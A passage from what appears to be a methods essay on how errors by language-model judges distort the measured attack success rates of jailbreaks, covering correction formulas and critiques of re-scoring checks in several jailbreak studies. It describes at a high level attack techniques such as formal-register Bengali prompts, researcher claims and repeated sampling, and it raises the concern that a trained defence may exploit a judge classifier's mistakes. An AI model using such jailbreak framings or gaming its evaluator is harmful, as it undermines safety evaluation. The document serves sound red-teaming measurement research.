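ASR₂ = FPR₂ + [(TPR₂ − FPR₂) / (TPR₁ − FPR₁)] × (ASR₁ − FPR₁)

The two judges' expected ASRs therefore correlate perfectly across models, however inaccurate the judges are. Suppose one judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%, and another has a TPR of 35% and an FPR of 25%, which is barely better than flagging at random. For three models with true rates of 10, 30 and 50%, the good judge's expected ASRs are 11.3, 29.9 and 48.5% and the bad judge's are 26, 28 and 30%, which gives a correlation of r = 1.

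In real data, sampling noise would usually disrupt this pattern. With 200 responses per model, the bad judge's ASR has a standard error of about 3 points, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring models. A high correlation in a real evaluation is therefore some evidence that neither judge is this weak. A departure from a straight line that noise can't explain is more informative, because it means at least one judge's error rates differ between models.

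Researchers who accept that their judge is biased may still expect the bias to cancel when they compare models, since the same judge scored all of them. The equation shows that this is half right. Subtracting one model's expected ASR from another's removes the constant FPR, but leaves the multiplier:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

Judge errors shrink the difference between two attack success rates without changing its direction. With the invented judge, a true gap of 20 points appears as 14. Two papers that test the same defence on the same model with different judges can therefore report different improvements, even if both judges are perfectly consistent. The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from noise, so detecting it with the same confidence takes roughly 1/(TPR − FPR)² times as many responses, or about twice as many here.

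Judge errors distort relative improvements more, because false positives don't go away when a model gets safer. If a defence cuts the true rate from 40% to 2%, it prevents 95% of successful attacks, but the invented judge's ASR falls from 38% to 11.4%, a reduction of only 70%. A judge preserves the ratio between two ASRs only if its FPR is 0, since the ASR is then TPR × a. This is a reason to prefer a judge with few false positives, even if it misses some harm.

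### When errors differ between models

All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. Out of 100 responses from each system, the judge gets 20 wrong. On the first system it misses 12 harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the ASR is 4 points too low. On the second it misses 5 and wrongly flags 15, so the ASR is 10 points too high. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so a judge that is 80% accurate can produce an ASR that is off by up to 20 points in either direction.

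A judge can have different error rates on different models without favouring any of them, because the models write different kinds of responses. Suppose a judge never flags a plain refusal but flags 40% of harmless responses that discuss the topic without giving useful help. If one eighth of Model X's harmless responses are discussions of this kind and the rest are plain refusals, the judge's false positive rate (FPR) on X is 5%. If three quarters of Model Y's harmless responses are discussions, the judge's FPR on Y is 30%.

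Let the true rates be 30% for X and 20% for Y, and let the TPR be 90% for both. The expected ASRs are

X: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%

Y: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 42%

The safer model looks considerably worse. Using a second judge with the same weakness won't reveal the mistake. If the second judge flags a third of the harmless discussions and 80% of the harmful responses, it gives X an ASR of about 27% and Y 36%, so both judges reverse the ranking. For any other model with these flagging rates, the second judge's ASR will be between 83% and 89% of the first's, because it flags each kind of response between 83% and 89% as often. Across a varied set of models, the correlation between the two judges' ASRs would be very close to 1.

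The safer the models, the smaller the difference in FPR needed to reverse their ranking. In the example, Y's FPR has to exceed about 16% before Y looks worse than X. If the true rates were 3% and 2% instead, an FPR of 5% on the first model and 6% on the second would reverse the ranking, because nearly all of the responses are harmless and can therefore produce false positives. Differences in TPR matter most for models that give harmful help most of the time.

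Chouldechova and colleagues cite several signs that this happens in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that, in their tests of adaptive jailbreaks, both of their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely produced such false positives on other models. Other researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own outputs when judging. In HarmBench, the ASR falls as the target model writes more tokens. Adding text to the end of a harmful response shouldn't usually make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rates change with length.

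Error rates can differ between attacks for similar reasons. Some attacks add strings of gibberish to the prompt, which may make the target model produce nonsense that judges then flag. One team found that its judge flagged responses made up entirely of special tokens (markers that models use internally, for example to end a text), and filtered these out. Error rates can also shift in tests of a defence if the defended model hedges more or adds warnings and the change in style affects the judge's verdicts. So using the same judge throughout guarantees that a measured gap has the right direction only if the judge's error rates are close enough on both sides of the comparison, and researchers need labels for both sides to check this.

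### False positives over repeated attempts

If an evaluation counts a request as broken when any of several attempts succeeds, false positives accumulate. The chance that a judge wrongly flags at least one of K independent harmless responses is

1 − (1 − FPR)^K

If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags any of 100 attempts, and the judge's errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% would give a model that never gives harmful help an ASR of 63%. A judge with an FPR of 0.1% would give the same model 9.5%. On single attempts these two judges differ by less than one point, so a re-scoring check on single attempts could easily miss a difference that grows to 54 points over 100 attempts.

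The 63% figure depends on the judge's mistakes being independent. If the judge always errs on the same few requests, because some phrase in the response triggers the error, further attempts raise the figure less. Real judges presumably fall between these extremes.

The same formula applies to genuine successes, with the success probability in place of the FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to argue that repeating a request is a strong attack. They used a high randomness setting to sample 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unmodified requests, and counted a request as broken if any response was judged a success. The ASR was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best jailbreak on the same model in an earlier study, which used a different judge. However, if errors are independent, an FPR of 3.5% would produce an ASR of 0.83 even if no response were harmful. Some responses may still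 have been harmful, but we can't tell from the ASR unless the judge's FPR is known to be well below 3.5%.

### Four judges on the same responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the truth. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small open models (Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5) given a short rubric that asked for a yes or no.

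Gao reports precision and recall, which are enough to reconstruct the ASRs. Phi-3.5-mini correctly flagged 175 responses with a recall of 0.648, so the human labels marked about 270 of the 596 responses as harmful, an ASR of 45%. Its precision was 0.810, so it flagged about 216 responses in total, an ASR of 36%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | ASR | ASR × precision | TPR − FPR |
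|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 53% | 44% | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.13 | 36% | 29% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.01 | 8% | 8% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 3% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Human majority | | | | 45% | | |

The success rate on the same responses ranges from 3% to 53% across the four judges. The last column is the factor by which each judge shrinks the gap between two models, if its error rates are constant. A true gap of 20 points would appear as about 16 points with the HarmBench classifier and about 1 point with Qwen2.5-3B.

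These numbers probably overstate the problem for current evaluations. The three general-purpose judges are small, and Gao ran compressed versions of them on one graphics processor, didn't tune their prompts and didn't test frontier judges. Gao acknowledges that a recall of 6% may be due as much to the wording of the rubric as to the model. The study uses a single dataset, whose purpose was to validate the HarmBench classifier, so that judge may have had an advantage. Gao is the sole author and worked at a company called Veyon Solutions. The results are good evidence that a judge can have excellent precision while missing most of the harm, but not that the judges in most published evaluations are this bad.

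### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends reporting both the raw ASR and the ASR multiplied by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest raw ASR, which tries many random variations of a prompt, has the lowest ASR after this correction.

The correction doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed. Precision equals TPR × a divided by the ASR, so multiplying it by the ASR leaves TPR × a, which equals the true rate a only if the judge catches every harmful response. The HarmBench classifier catches 97% of them, so its corrected figure of 44% is close to the 45% from human labels. For the other three judges, the raw ASR was already too low, and the correction lowers it further. Gao says the correction doesn't fix low recall and recommends it mainly for judges that flag too many responses, like the HarmBench classifier.

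Researchers also can't apply a precision figure from one model to a safer one, because precision is lower on the safer model. Suppose the HarmBench classifier kept the same TPR and FPR on a safer model with a true ASR of 5%. The measured ASR would be about 20%, and only a quarter of the responses flagged as successful attacks would be correctly flagged. Multiplying the measured ASR by the old precision of 0.835 would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

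### Inverting the equation

The more complete correction is to solve the ASR equation for a:

estimated a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language model judges. With the invented judge's error rates, it gives (24 − 10) / 70 = 20% for the first model and (13.5 − 10) / 70 = 5% for the safer model, both correct. Unlike the precision correction, this one also works for other models as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The estimate can be negative if the measured ASR is lower than the FPR, in which case researchers usually report 0.

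Dividing by TPR − FPR (Youden's J) also magnifies sampling error. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's data, J is about 0.053, so the correction multiplies sampling error by about 19. The ASR of 3% measured with this judge has a standard error of 0.7 points over 596 responses, which the correction raises to 13 points. The 95% interval for the corrected rate would span more than 50 points even if the error rates were known exactly. For the HarmBench classifier, the multiplier is only 1.2.

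In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a sample of responses with human labels, the calibration set, and this adds more uncertainty. The standard error that Lee and colleagues use (before small-sample adjustments) has one term for each source:

SE = √[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set. Scoring more responses with the judge shrinks only the first term. When a is small, the FPR term matters most, so it helps to label more harmless responses than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, using 1,000 test responses and 200 labels. Ordinary confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few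 values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The formula's main weakness is its assumption that the judge's error rates carry over from one model to another. Suppose researchers calibrate the judge on model X from the ranking example, where the TPR is 90% and the FPR 5%, and use those rates to correct the scores of both X and Y. The corrected rate for X is 30%, which is right. For Y it is (42 − 5) / 85, or 43.5%, although the true rate is 20%. The correction makes Y look 13.5 points worse than X instead of 11.5, when Y is actually 10 points better.

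*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data. The judges graded answers to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, not jailbreaks, so a positive verdict means a correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored Gemma 3 lower, by 12.7 and 11.5 points, so adding a second judge would have made the wrong conclusion look more secure. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, the deficits grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the 95% intervals excluded the true difference. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen.

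Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero before sharing a calibration set. A large difference is a useful warning sign, but a difference near zero isn't enough to justify sharing, because both the TPR and the FPR need to match. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a significant gap between two models that were almost exactly tied. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is 0.6 for both systems, and the ASRs still differ by 14 points.

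If researchers calibrate two judges on one model, re-score another model's responses with both, and get corrected attack success rates that clearly disagree, then at least one judge's error rates didn't carry over to the second model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the error rates did carry over, because both judges' error rates may have changed in the same way.

### Prediction-powered inference

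Another approach avoids estimating the TPR and FPR altogether. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled responses, and subtracts that difference from the judge's ASR on the rest:

estimated a = ASR on unlabelled responses − (ASR − human rate on labelled responses)

If the judge flags 24% of the labelled responses and people label 20% of them as harmful, the correction subtracts 4 points from the judge's ASR on the unlabelled responses. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the human rate instead and adds λ times the difference between the judge's ASRs on the unlabelled and labelled responses, with λ chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. When the judge is nearly useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the human rate, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula would divide by a number close to 0.

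*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples, if the labelled responses are a random sample from the same source as the rest. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the model's attack success rate. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

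The difference is easy to see with the invented judge. Suppose that people label 200 of a model's responses, the judge scores another 2,000, and the true rate is 20%. The variance formulas of Chen and colleagues give these approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR from the judge | 24% | ± 1.9 points |
| Human labels only | 20% | ± 5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | ± 6.9 points |
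| PPI | 20% | ± 5.1 points |
| PPI++ | 20% | ± 4.3 points |

The raw ASR has the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse than using the 200 labels alone, without the judge's 2,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues find the same with real judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Even PPI++ narrows the margin only from 5.5 to 4.3 points here, a useful gain but much smaller than one might hope for from 2,000 extra verdicts.

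PPI needs labels from the model under evaluation. Applying the first model's 4-point correction to the safer model would give 13.5 − 4, or 9.5%, instead of 5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula handles that case correctly, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it when the calibration set has a different share of positives from the test set. But it works with another model's labels only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Fiedler shows that tuning λ doesn't remove this limit, because PPI++ is unbiased with another model's labels only when λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

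Labeling some responses from each model is therefore safer when comparing models. This takes many labels (2,000 for ten models at 200 each) and still doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true value. All of these methods also treat the human labels as the truth, so any mistakes in the labels carry over into the estimates.

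Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for making better use of a small number of labels. It estimates the true rate, the TPR and the FPR together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the labels. This reduces noise but introduces some bias if the range is wrong. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to comparable methods. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence, and allows different error rates in each group, reduced it by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative. These maximum gains come mostly from settings with few labels. The method still needs labels from the model under test.

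### Testing against a limit

If the question is only whether a model meets a limit, researchers can convert the limit to the judge's scale instead of converting the ASR to a true rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this by putting the limit L into the ASR equation:

converted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

For the invented judge, a limit of 20% becomes 24%. A model with a measured ASR of 22% would fail under the original limit, even though its estimated true rate is 17%.

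An ASR just below 24% isn't enough to pass either, because the sample and the estimated error rates are both uncertain. Feng and colleagues subtract a safety margin so that a model at or above the limit has at most a chosen chance of passing, such as 5%. The margin combines the same three sources of error as the Rogan-Gladen standard error. With 200 labels and 2,000 judge verdicts, it is about 4 points, so the model passes if its ASR is below 19.9%, which is close to the original 20% only by coincidence. An ASR of 19.9% corresponds to an estimated true rate of 14.2%, so a model needs to be well under the limit to pass. About 85% of the variance used to calculate the margin comes from the uncertain error rates, and more judge verdicts can't reduce that part.

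A test using only the 200 human labels would be slightly less demanding, and would pass a model with an observed rate below about 15.3%. Feng and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for adding it to make the test more powerful. They also find a large gap between the test with estimated error rates and an ideal version that uses the exact rates. They accept that PPI is often more powerful, but prefer their test because it shows how good the judge is and which kind of mistake limits it.

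### Mapping one judge's scale onto another's

For graded scores, researchers can also try to translate one judge's scale into another's, or into a human scale. The simplest method fits a straight line. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates an offset and a slope for each judge from responses with human scores. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits the best-matching curve that never goes down. Quantile matching, which *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts for judges, maps each judge score to the human score at the same percentile.

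Fitting judges' scores to human scores makes them more comparable. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) fits a transformation on conversations with human scores, because a new judge's scores aren't comparable with those from earlier judges or from people. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three judges graded medical diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. Isotonic regression on 330 expert evaluations removed each judge's average offset and greatly improved the agreement between judges. It also compressed the scores, because it raised all of them while the maximum stayed at 5. After a mapping like this, judges agree more closely partly because each has been fitted to the same target.

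If a mapping keeps all the scores in the same order, applying a threshold to the mapped scores is the same as applying a different threshold to the original ones. Changing the threshold can reduce missed harm while increasing false alarms, but if the judge scored a harmless response above a harmful one, no threshold will flag only the harmful one. Including other information about the response in the mapping can help. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes the response's length, because judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality, and accounts for the uncertainty of the fitted curve in the final interval.

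A mapping fitted to another judge instead of human labels contains no information about the true ASRs. In the ranking example, the first judge gave models X and Y ASRs of 30.5% and 42%, and the second gave them about 27% and 36%. A straight line can map the second pair exactly onto the first, so the two judges would agree perfectly on both models and still rank the safer model as more dangerous.

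## Re-scoring checks in published evaluations

Several papers from 2026 re-score their own stored responses with other judges, and most conclude that their findings hold. Some also report enough numbers to show which results changed with the judge, including a few that the papers don't discuss.

### Two judges on a Bengali benchmark

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 879 harmful prompts in Bengali and English and stored all 15,822 responses. The first judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each response as a refusal, a discussion of law or policy, partial help or full help. The main attack success rate (ASR) counts both partial and full help as successes. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored every response.

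The overall ASR was 53.6% with Claude as the judge and 50.0% with Gemini. Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.787 for harmful versus harmless and 0.626 for the four labels. Their per-model ASRs correlated at r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.981.

These figures imply that the judges disagreed on about 11% of the responses, or roughly 1,700. Claude alone flagged about 1,100 of these and Gemini alone about 560, so much of the disagreement cancelled out in the overall rate. The models' ASRs range from 4% to 90%, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Some reordering can also occur even when ρ is 0.981. For example, ρ would have this value if the 18 models were split into nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking and the two models in each pair swapped places.

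Islam and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under either judge. But their main finding concerns writing style, not the overall ASR or the ranking of models. They found that a request written in formal Bengali, like a newspaper investigation, succeeds 17 percentage points more often than the same request written as a casual message. They don't report the size of this gap under Gemini, and the judges' overall agreement doesn't guarantee that it holds. If about 550 of the responses that only Claude flagged were answers to formal Bengali prompts, and the judges otherwise agreed on both styles, the gap would disappear under Gemini.

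The paper has better evidence elsewhere. Islam and colleagues also ran two safety classifiers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard 4, and report how often each flagged the responses to each style of prompt. Claude's labels give another version of the ASR, which counts only full help.

| Scored by | Direct English | English, claiming to be a researcher | Formal Bengali | Casual Bengali |
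|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, partial or full help | 50.4% | 53.4% | 63.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude, full help only | 18.7% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 54.0% | 59.9% | 74.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 3.3% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

The main finding survives in all four rows, although the gap between formal and casual Bengali ranges from 2 points to 21. The other comparisons are less stable. Moving from direct English to formal Bengali raises the ASR by 13 points if partial help counts and lowers it by 5 if only full help counts, even though both figures come from the same judge and the same labels. Claiming to be a researcher raises the ASR by 3 points with Claude and 6 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but lowers it by nearly 16 with Llama Guard 4. (The comparison with the classifiers isn't exact, because their verdicts overlap with Claude's on only 65% and 78% of the responses.)

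Claude and Llama Guard 4 agree barely more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.014. A difference in threshold can't fully explain this, because kappa could reach about 0.27 if Llama Guard 4 only applied a higher threshold than Claude. Islam and colleagues attribute the low agreement to threshold because Llama Guard 4 flags 15.4% of responses, close to the 15.8% that Claude labels as full help. But those rates match only on average. Llama Guard 4 flags far fewer responses than Claude labels as full help when the user claims to be a researcher, and far more in casual Bengali.

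The definition of success can also reverse the order of two models. GPT-4.1-mini has a higher ASR than DeepSeek-V4-Pro if partial help counts (79.3% against 74.6%), but less than half the ASR if only full help counts (20.5% against 45.7%). The correlations with Gemini use the ASR that includes partial help, so they don't show whether the judges would agree on a ranking by full help.

### A large effect under several judges

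Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, study defences that developers add around a model. One of these, ECSO, has the model check its own answer for harm, but only if the user's message includes an image. Attaching an unrelated picture therefore switches the check on. They measured how much this lowered the ASR for five target models and two prompt formats, with 100 prompts in each condition. They first used gpt-5-nano as the judge and later re-scored the stored responses with gpt-5-mini.

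The picture lowered the ASR under both judges in nine of the ten combinations, and every drop was statistically significant. In the tenth, the ASR was already close to zero. The new judge flagged fewer responses, so the average ASR was 6.8 points lower over 60 conditions and 12.3 points lower where there was no defence. The average drop across the nine combinations changed little, from 47 points to 42. Individual drops changed more, with one shrinking from 46 points to 29 and another growing from 15 to 24.

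The ranking of the target models changed too, although the paper makes no claim about it. These are the ASRs for one of the two prompt formats without a picture, when ECSO does nothing:

| Target model | gpt-5-nano | gpt-5-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 54% | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 59% | 39% | −20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 52% | −4 |
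| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 42% | −13 |

Flash-Lite is the third most vulnerable model under the first judge and the safest under the second. Claude goes from 3 points safer than Flash-Lite to 13 points less safe. With 100 prompts per model, the 3-point difference could easily be chance, and the 13-point difference is borderline. But both judges scored the same responses, so sampling of prompts or responses can't explain the 16-point shift. The first judge must have flagged many Flash-Lite responses that the second scored as harmless, and few such responses from Claude.

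A correlation coefficient would have hidden this, because the two judges correlate at r = 0.98 across all 20 ASRs in the comparison (five models, two formats, with and without the picture). Most of that correlation comes from the large difference in ASR between prompts with and without the picture.

In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues had three more judges from three companies, alongside gpt-5-nano, score the stored responses from 40 conditions. All four judges agreed on the direction and significance of the effect. On the prompt format where they disagreed most, their ASRs differed by a factor of two to four. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to responses that contain working code without the harmful part, which some judges count as successful jailbreaks and others don't. They say no judge-independent answer exists, so they advise against comparing their ASRs with those in papers that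 use a different judge.

The four judges agree on the direction of the effect, but a drop this large is hard for a judge to miss. Suppose a defence cuts the true number of harmful responses from 65 in 100 to 5, and a judge detects only a fifth of them but raises no false alarms. It would report a fall from 13 to 1, which is clearly significant. The paper uses McNemar's test, which depends only on the prompts where the verdict changes. Six changes in one direction and none in the other are enough for p = 0.03. So all four judges can find a significant drop even if some of them miss most of the harm. They would be much less likely to agree on a drop of five points.

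According to the paper's limitations section, every reported contrast survived re-scoring by the extra judges. But the check described in the appendix covers only the 40 conditions with and without the picture. The paper's later experiments include several small effects, and the appendix doesn't report whether they held under the other judges.

### Rankings and gaps across many models

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword rule with GPT-4o mini on a subsample of 493 requests to each of 79 models (38,947 judgments). The keyword rule gives higher attack success rates, and the two judges' rankings of the models correlate at ρ = 0.87. The paper concludes that its ranking results are robust to the choice of judge, and it reports both judges' figures where the rates themselves matter.

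If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a ρ of 0.87 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.68, so the judges order about one pair of models in six differently. That is nearly 500 of the 3,081 pairs among the 79 models. The judges would mostly agree on which models are among the safest and the least safe, but neither ranking would help much in choosing between two similar models. The paper also extends its conclusion to its "geometry-based" results, which concern predicting a model's vulnerability from its behaviour. A correlation between rankings doesn't test those predictions, but the prediction errors, which the paper reports for both judges, are more direct evidence.

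Levels can differ enormously even between recent, capable judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gave 6,840 attempts to five judges from different companies:

| Judge | Share of attempts called harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

The first four judges agree with one another on 81–89% of attempts, but Gemini agrees with them on only 53–59%, almost entirely because it has a much higher threshold for calling a response harmful. Gemini flags 20% of attempts, so it can agree with a judge that flags 66.5% on at most 53.5% of attempts, and with DeepSeek, which flags 58.3%, on at most about 62%. Its actual agreement is close to these limits, so it must rarely flag a response that the others don't flag.

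The study argues that because the same five judges score every target model, their biases shift all the rates in the same direction and leave the gaps between models intact. A shift in the same direction is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the gaps stay intact. Even a judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps, and one whose error rates vary between models, as they apparently did for Flash-Lite and Claude, can reverse them. The study has better evidence in a separate check, which directly tests whether the models stay in the same order as the number of votes required for a success rises from one to five.

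The judges were also given only attempts that an earlier step had flagged as candidate successes, so re-scoring couldn't recover harmful responses that this step had missed.

### Why the same judge should run twice

A judge's verdicts vary from run to run, so some of the disagreement between two judges would have appeared without a change of judge. Researchers can estimate how much by running the original judge twice on the same stored responses.

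*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) re-scored responses to check its main judge, GPT-OSS-120B. This judge scores responses from 0 to 100, and only a score of 100 counts as a pass. On a second run, it gave the same pass or fail verdict for 92.9% of responses. Other judges agreed with it on 77.7% to 89.6% of responses.

When the original judge is run twice, its verdicts differ on 7.1% of responses. The closest other judge disagrees with it on 10.4%, so switching to that judge adds only about 3 percentage points. The furthest judge disagrees on 22.3%, roughly three times the rate for a repeat run, which is clear evidence of a real difference. The high pass mark probably raises all three figures, since a response whose score falls from 100 to 95 changes from a pass to a fail.

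A judge can, however, agree with another judge more often than it agrees with itself. If a judge passes a given response with probability p, two of its runs disagree on that response with probability 2p(1 − p). A noiseless second judge that always gave the first judge's more common verdict would disagree with a single run with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and this is never more than 2p(1 − p). If GPT-OSS-120B is equally noisy on every response, its self-agreement of 92.9% means that each run gives the usual verdict 96.3% of the time, so the noiseless judge would agree with it at that rate. If the noise comes entirely from borderline responses that GPT-OSS-120B passes half the time, the noiseless judge would agree with it 92.9% of the time. A proper comparison therefore needs a repeat run of the second judge too.

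Zhang and colleagues got a repeat run almost by accident. ECSO does nothing without an image, so its no-image condition repeats the no-defence condition. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all 100 responses were identical in the two conditions, character for character, in both prompt formats. Any change in the verdicts must therefore have come from the judge. Seven verdicts changed in one format and three in the other, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the ASR moved by only one point in each. Switching the judge from gpt-5-nano to gpt-5-mini moved the same model's ASR by 15 and 20 points.

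The net change is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of changed verdicts, because it helps to tell noise from a difference in strictness.

The repeat also has to use stored responses. When Zhang and colleagues queried GPT-4o mini again, none of its responses matched the originals, and 14 or 15 verdicts in 100 changed. That figure includes noise from both the judge and the target model, so using it as a baseline would make a change of judge look more harmless than it is.

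A repeatable judge can still be inaccurate. A keyword rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, but the one *JailbreakBench* tested matched expert labels on only 56.0% of examples.

### What judges find easy to agree on

The guardrail study reports three quantities that depend on judgement to different degrees. When a filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence. The researchers count blocks by searching for that exact sentence, so changing the judge can't alter the count. Whether the target model itself refused is usually easy to judge, and the count of refusals changed by at most one point when the researchers had the responses judged again. It is much less clear whether a response gives harmful help, and the ASRs, which depend on that judgement, differed by a factor of two to four.

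The comparison isn't quite fair, because the paper doesn't describe checking the refusal counts with a judge from another company. But the multilingual evaluation discussed earlier used two judges for both refusals and harmful help, and they agreed almost perfectly on refusals but poorly on harmful help. Judges probably agree best when the answer can be checked against something definite, such as a fixed sentence or a plain refusal. If so, high agreement on a benchmark with checkable answers is weak evidence that the same judges would agree on free-text jailbreak responses.

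The Bengali results fit this explanation. Half of the responses to formal Bengali prompts got the label "partial help", often because the model wrote a news article that named criminal tactics without giving usable instructions. Under the grading instructions, such articles count as partial help, not as a discussion of policy. A second judge that follows this rule will tend to reproduce the result, but one that does not follow it might not.

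### Checks that miss the claim

A re-scoring check can be sound without testing the paper's main claim. *ShallowDefend* trains models to resist harmful requests that users build up over several messages, and reports that its lead over other defences holds under six judges. But the moderate φ coefficients it reports between these judges come from 3,738 conversations with a single model, trained with the paper's own defence, so they don't test the comparison with other defences.

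The paper's main results imply that one of the judges, gpt-5-mini, flagged only about 5% of this model's conversations. If another judge flagged 10%, the difference in strictness alone would limit φ to 0.69, so moderate coefficients are unsurprising. The coefficients also can't show whether the lead survives a change of judge, because that depends on how the judges score the competing defences. Checking it requires each judge's ASR for every defence.

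Whether a ranking survives a change of judge also depends on the size of the lead. With Qwen3-8B, the defence averages 93.4% safe responses, compared with 85.7% for its closest competitor, and a modest difference between judges is unlikely to reverse that order. But on MHJ, a set of human-written attacks, it leads the next-best defence by only 75.2% to 70.9%. That gap is already within sampling error, so a small change in the judge's error rates could put the other defence ahead.

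One of the two versions of the defence was rewarded during training for responses that the HarmBench classifier, one of the six judges, labelled safe. If that version learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the classifier would overrate it. Burzyński and colleagues face a similar problem, since GPT-OSS-120B is both their main judge and one of their target models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tests its claim more directly. It examines whether closely matched models, which it calls "MZ twins" after identical twins, are vulnerable to the same prompts. With human labels on 50 prompts, the correlation between twins is 0.184 higher than the correlation between models that share only a training recipe. With the judge's labels, the difference is 0.241. The effect is therefore 0.057 larger with the judge (95% interval −0.092 to 0.221), and the paper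 concludes that the judge doesn't create it.

That conclusion is reasonable, since the human labels alone show the effect, although the interval barely excludes zero (0.005 to 0.391). But the data can't rule out that the judge more than doubles the effect, because the upper end of the interval for the change is larger than the effect in the human labels. Saying only that the result "holds under both" would have hidden this uncertainty.

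### Who chooses the check

Gao points out that an author who hopes for a strong result can change the reported number by changing the judge, without any change in the target model's responses. Robustness checks allow the same freedom, because researchers usually choose the second judge, the responses to re-score and the pass mark themselves, and they have a result to defend.

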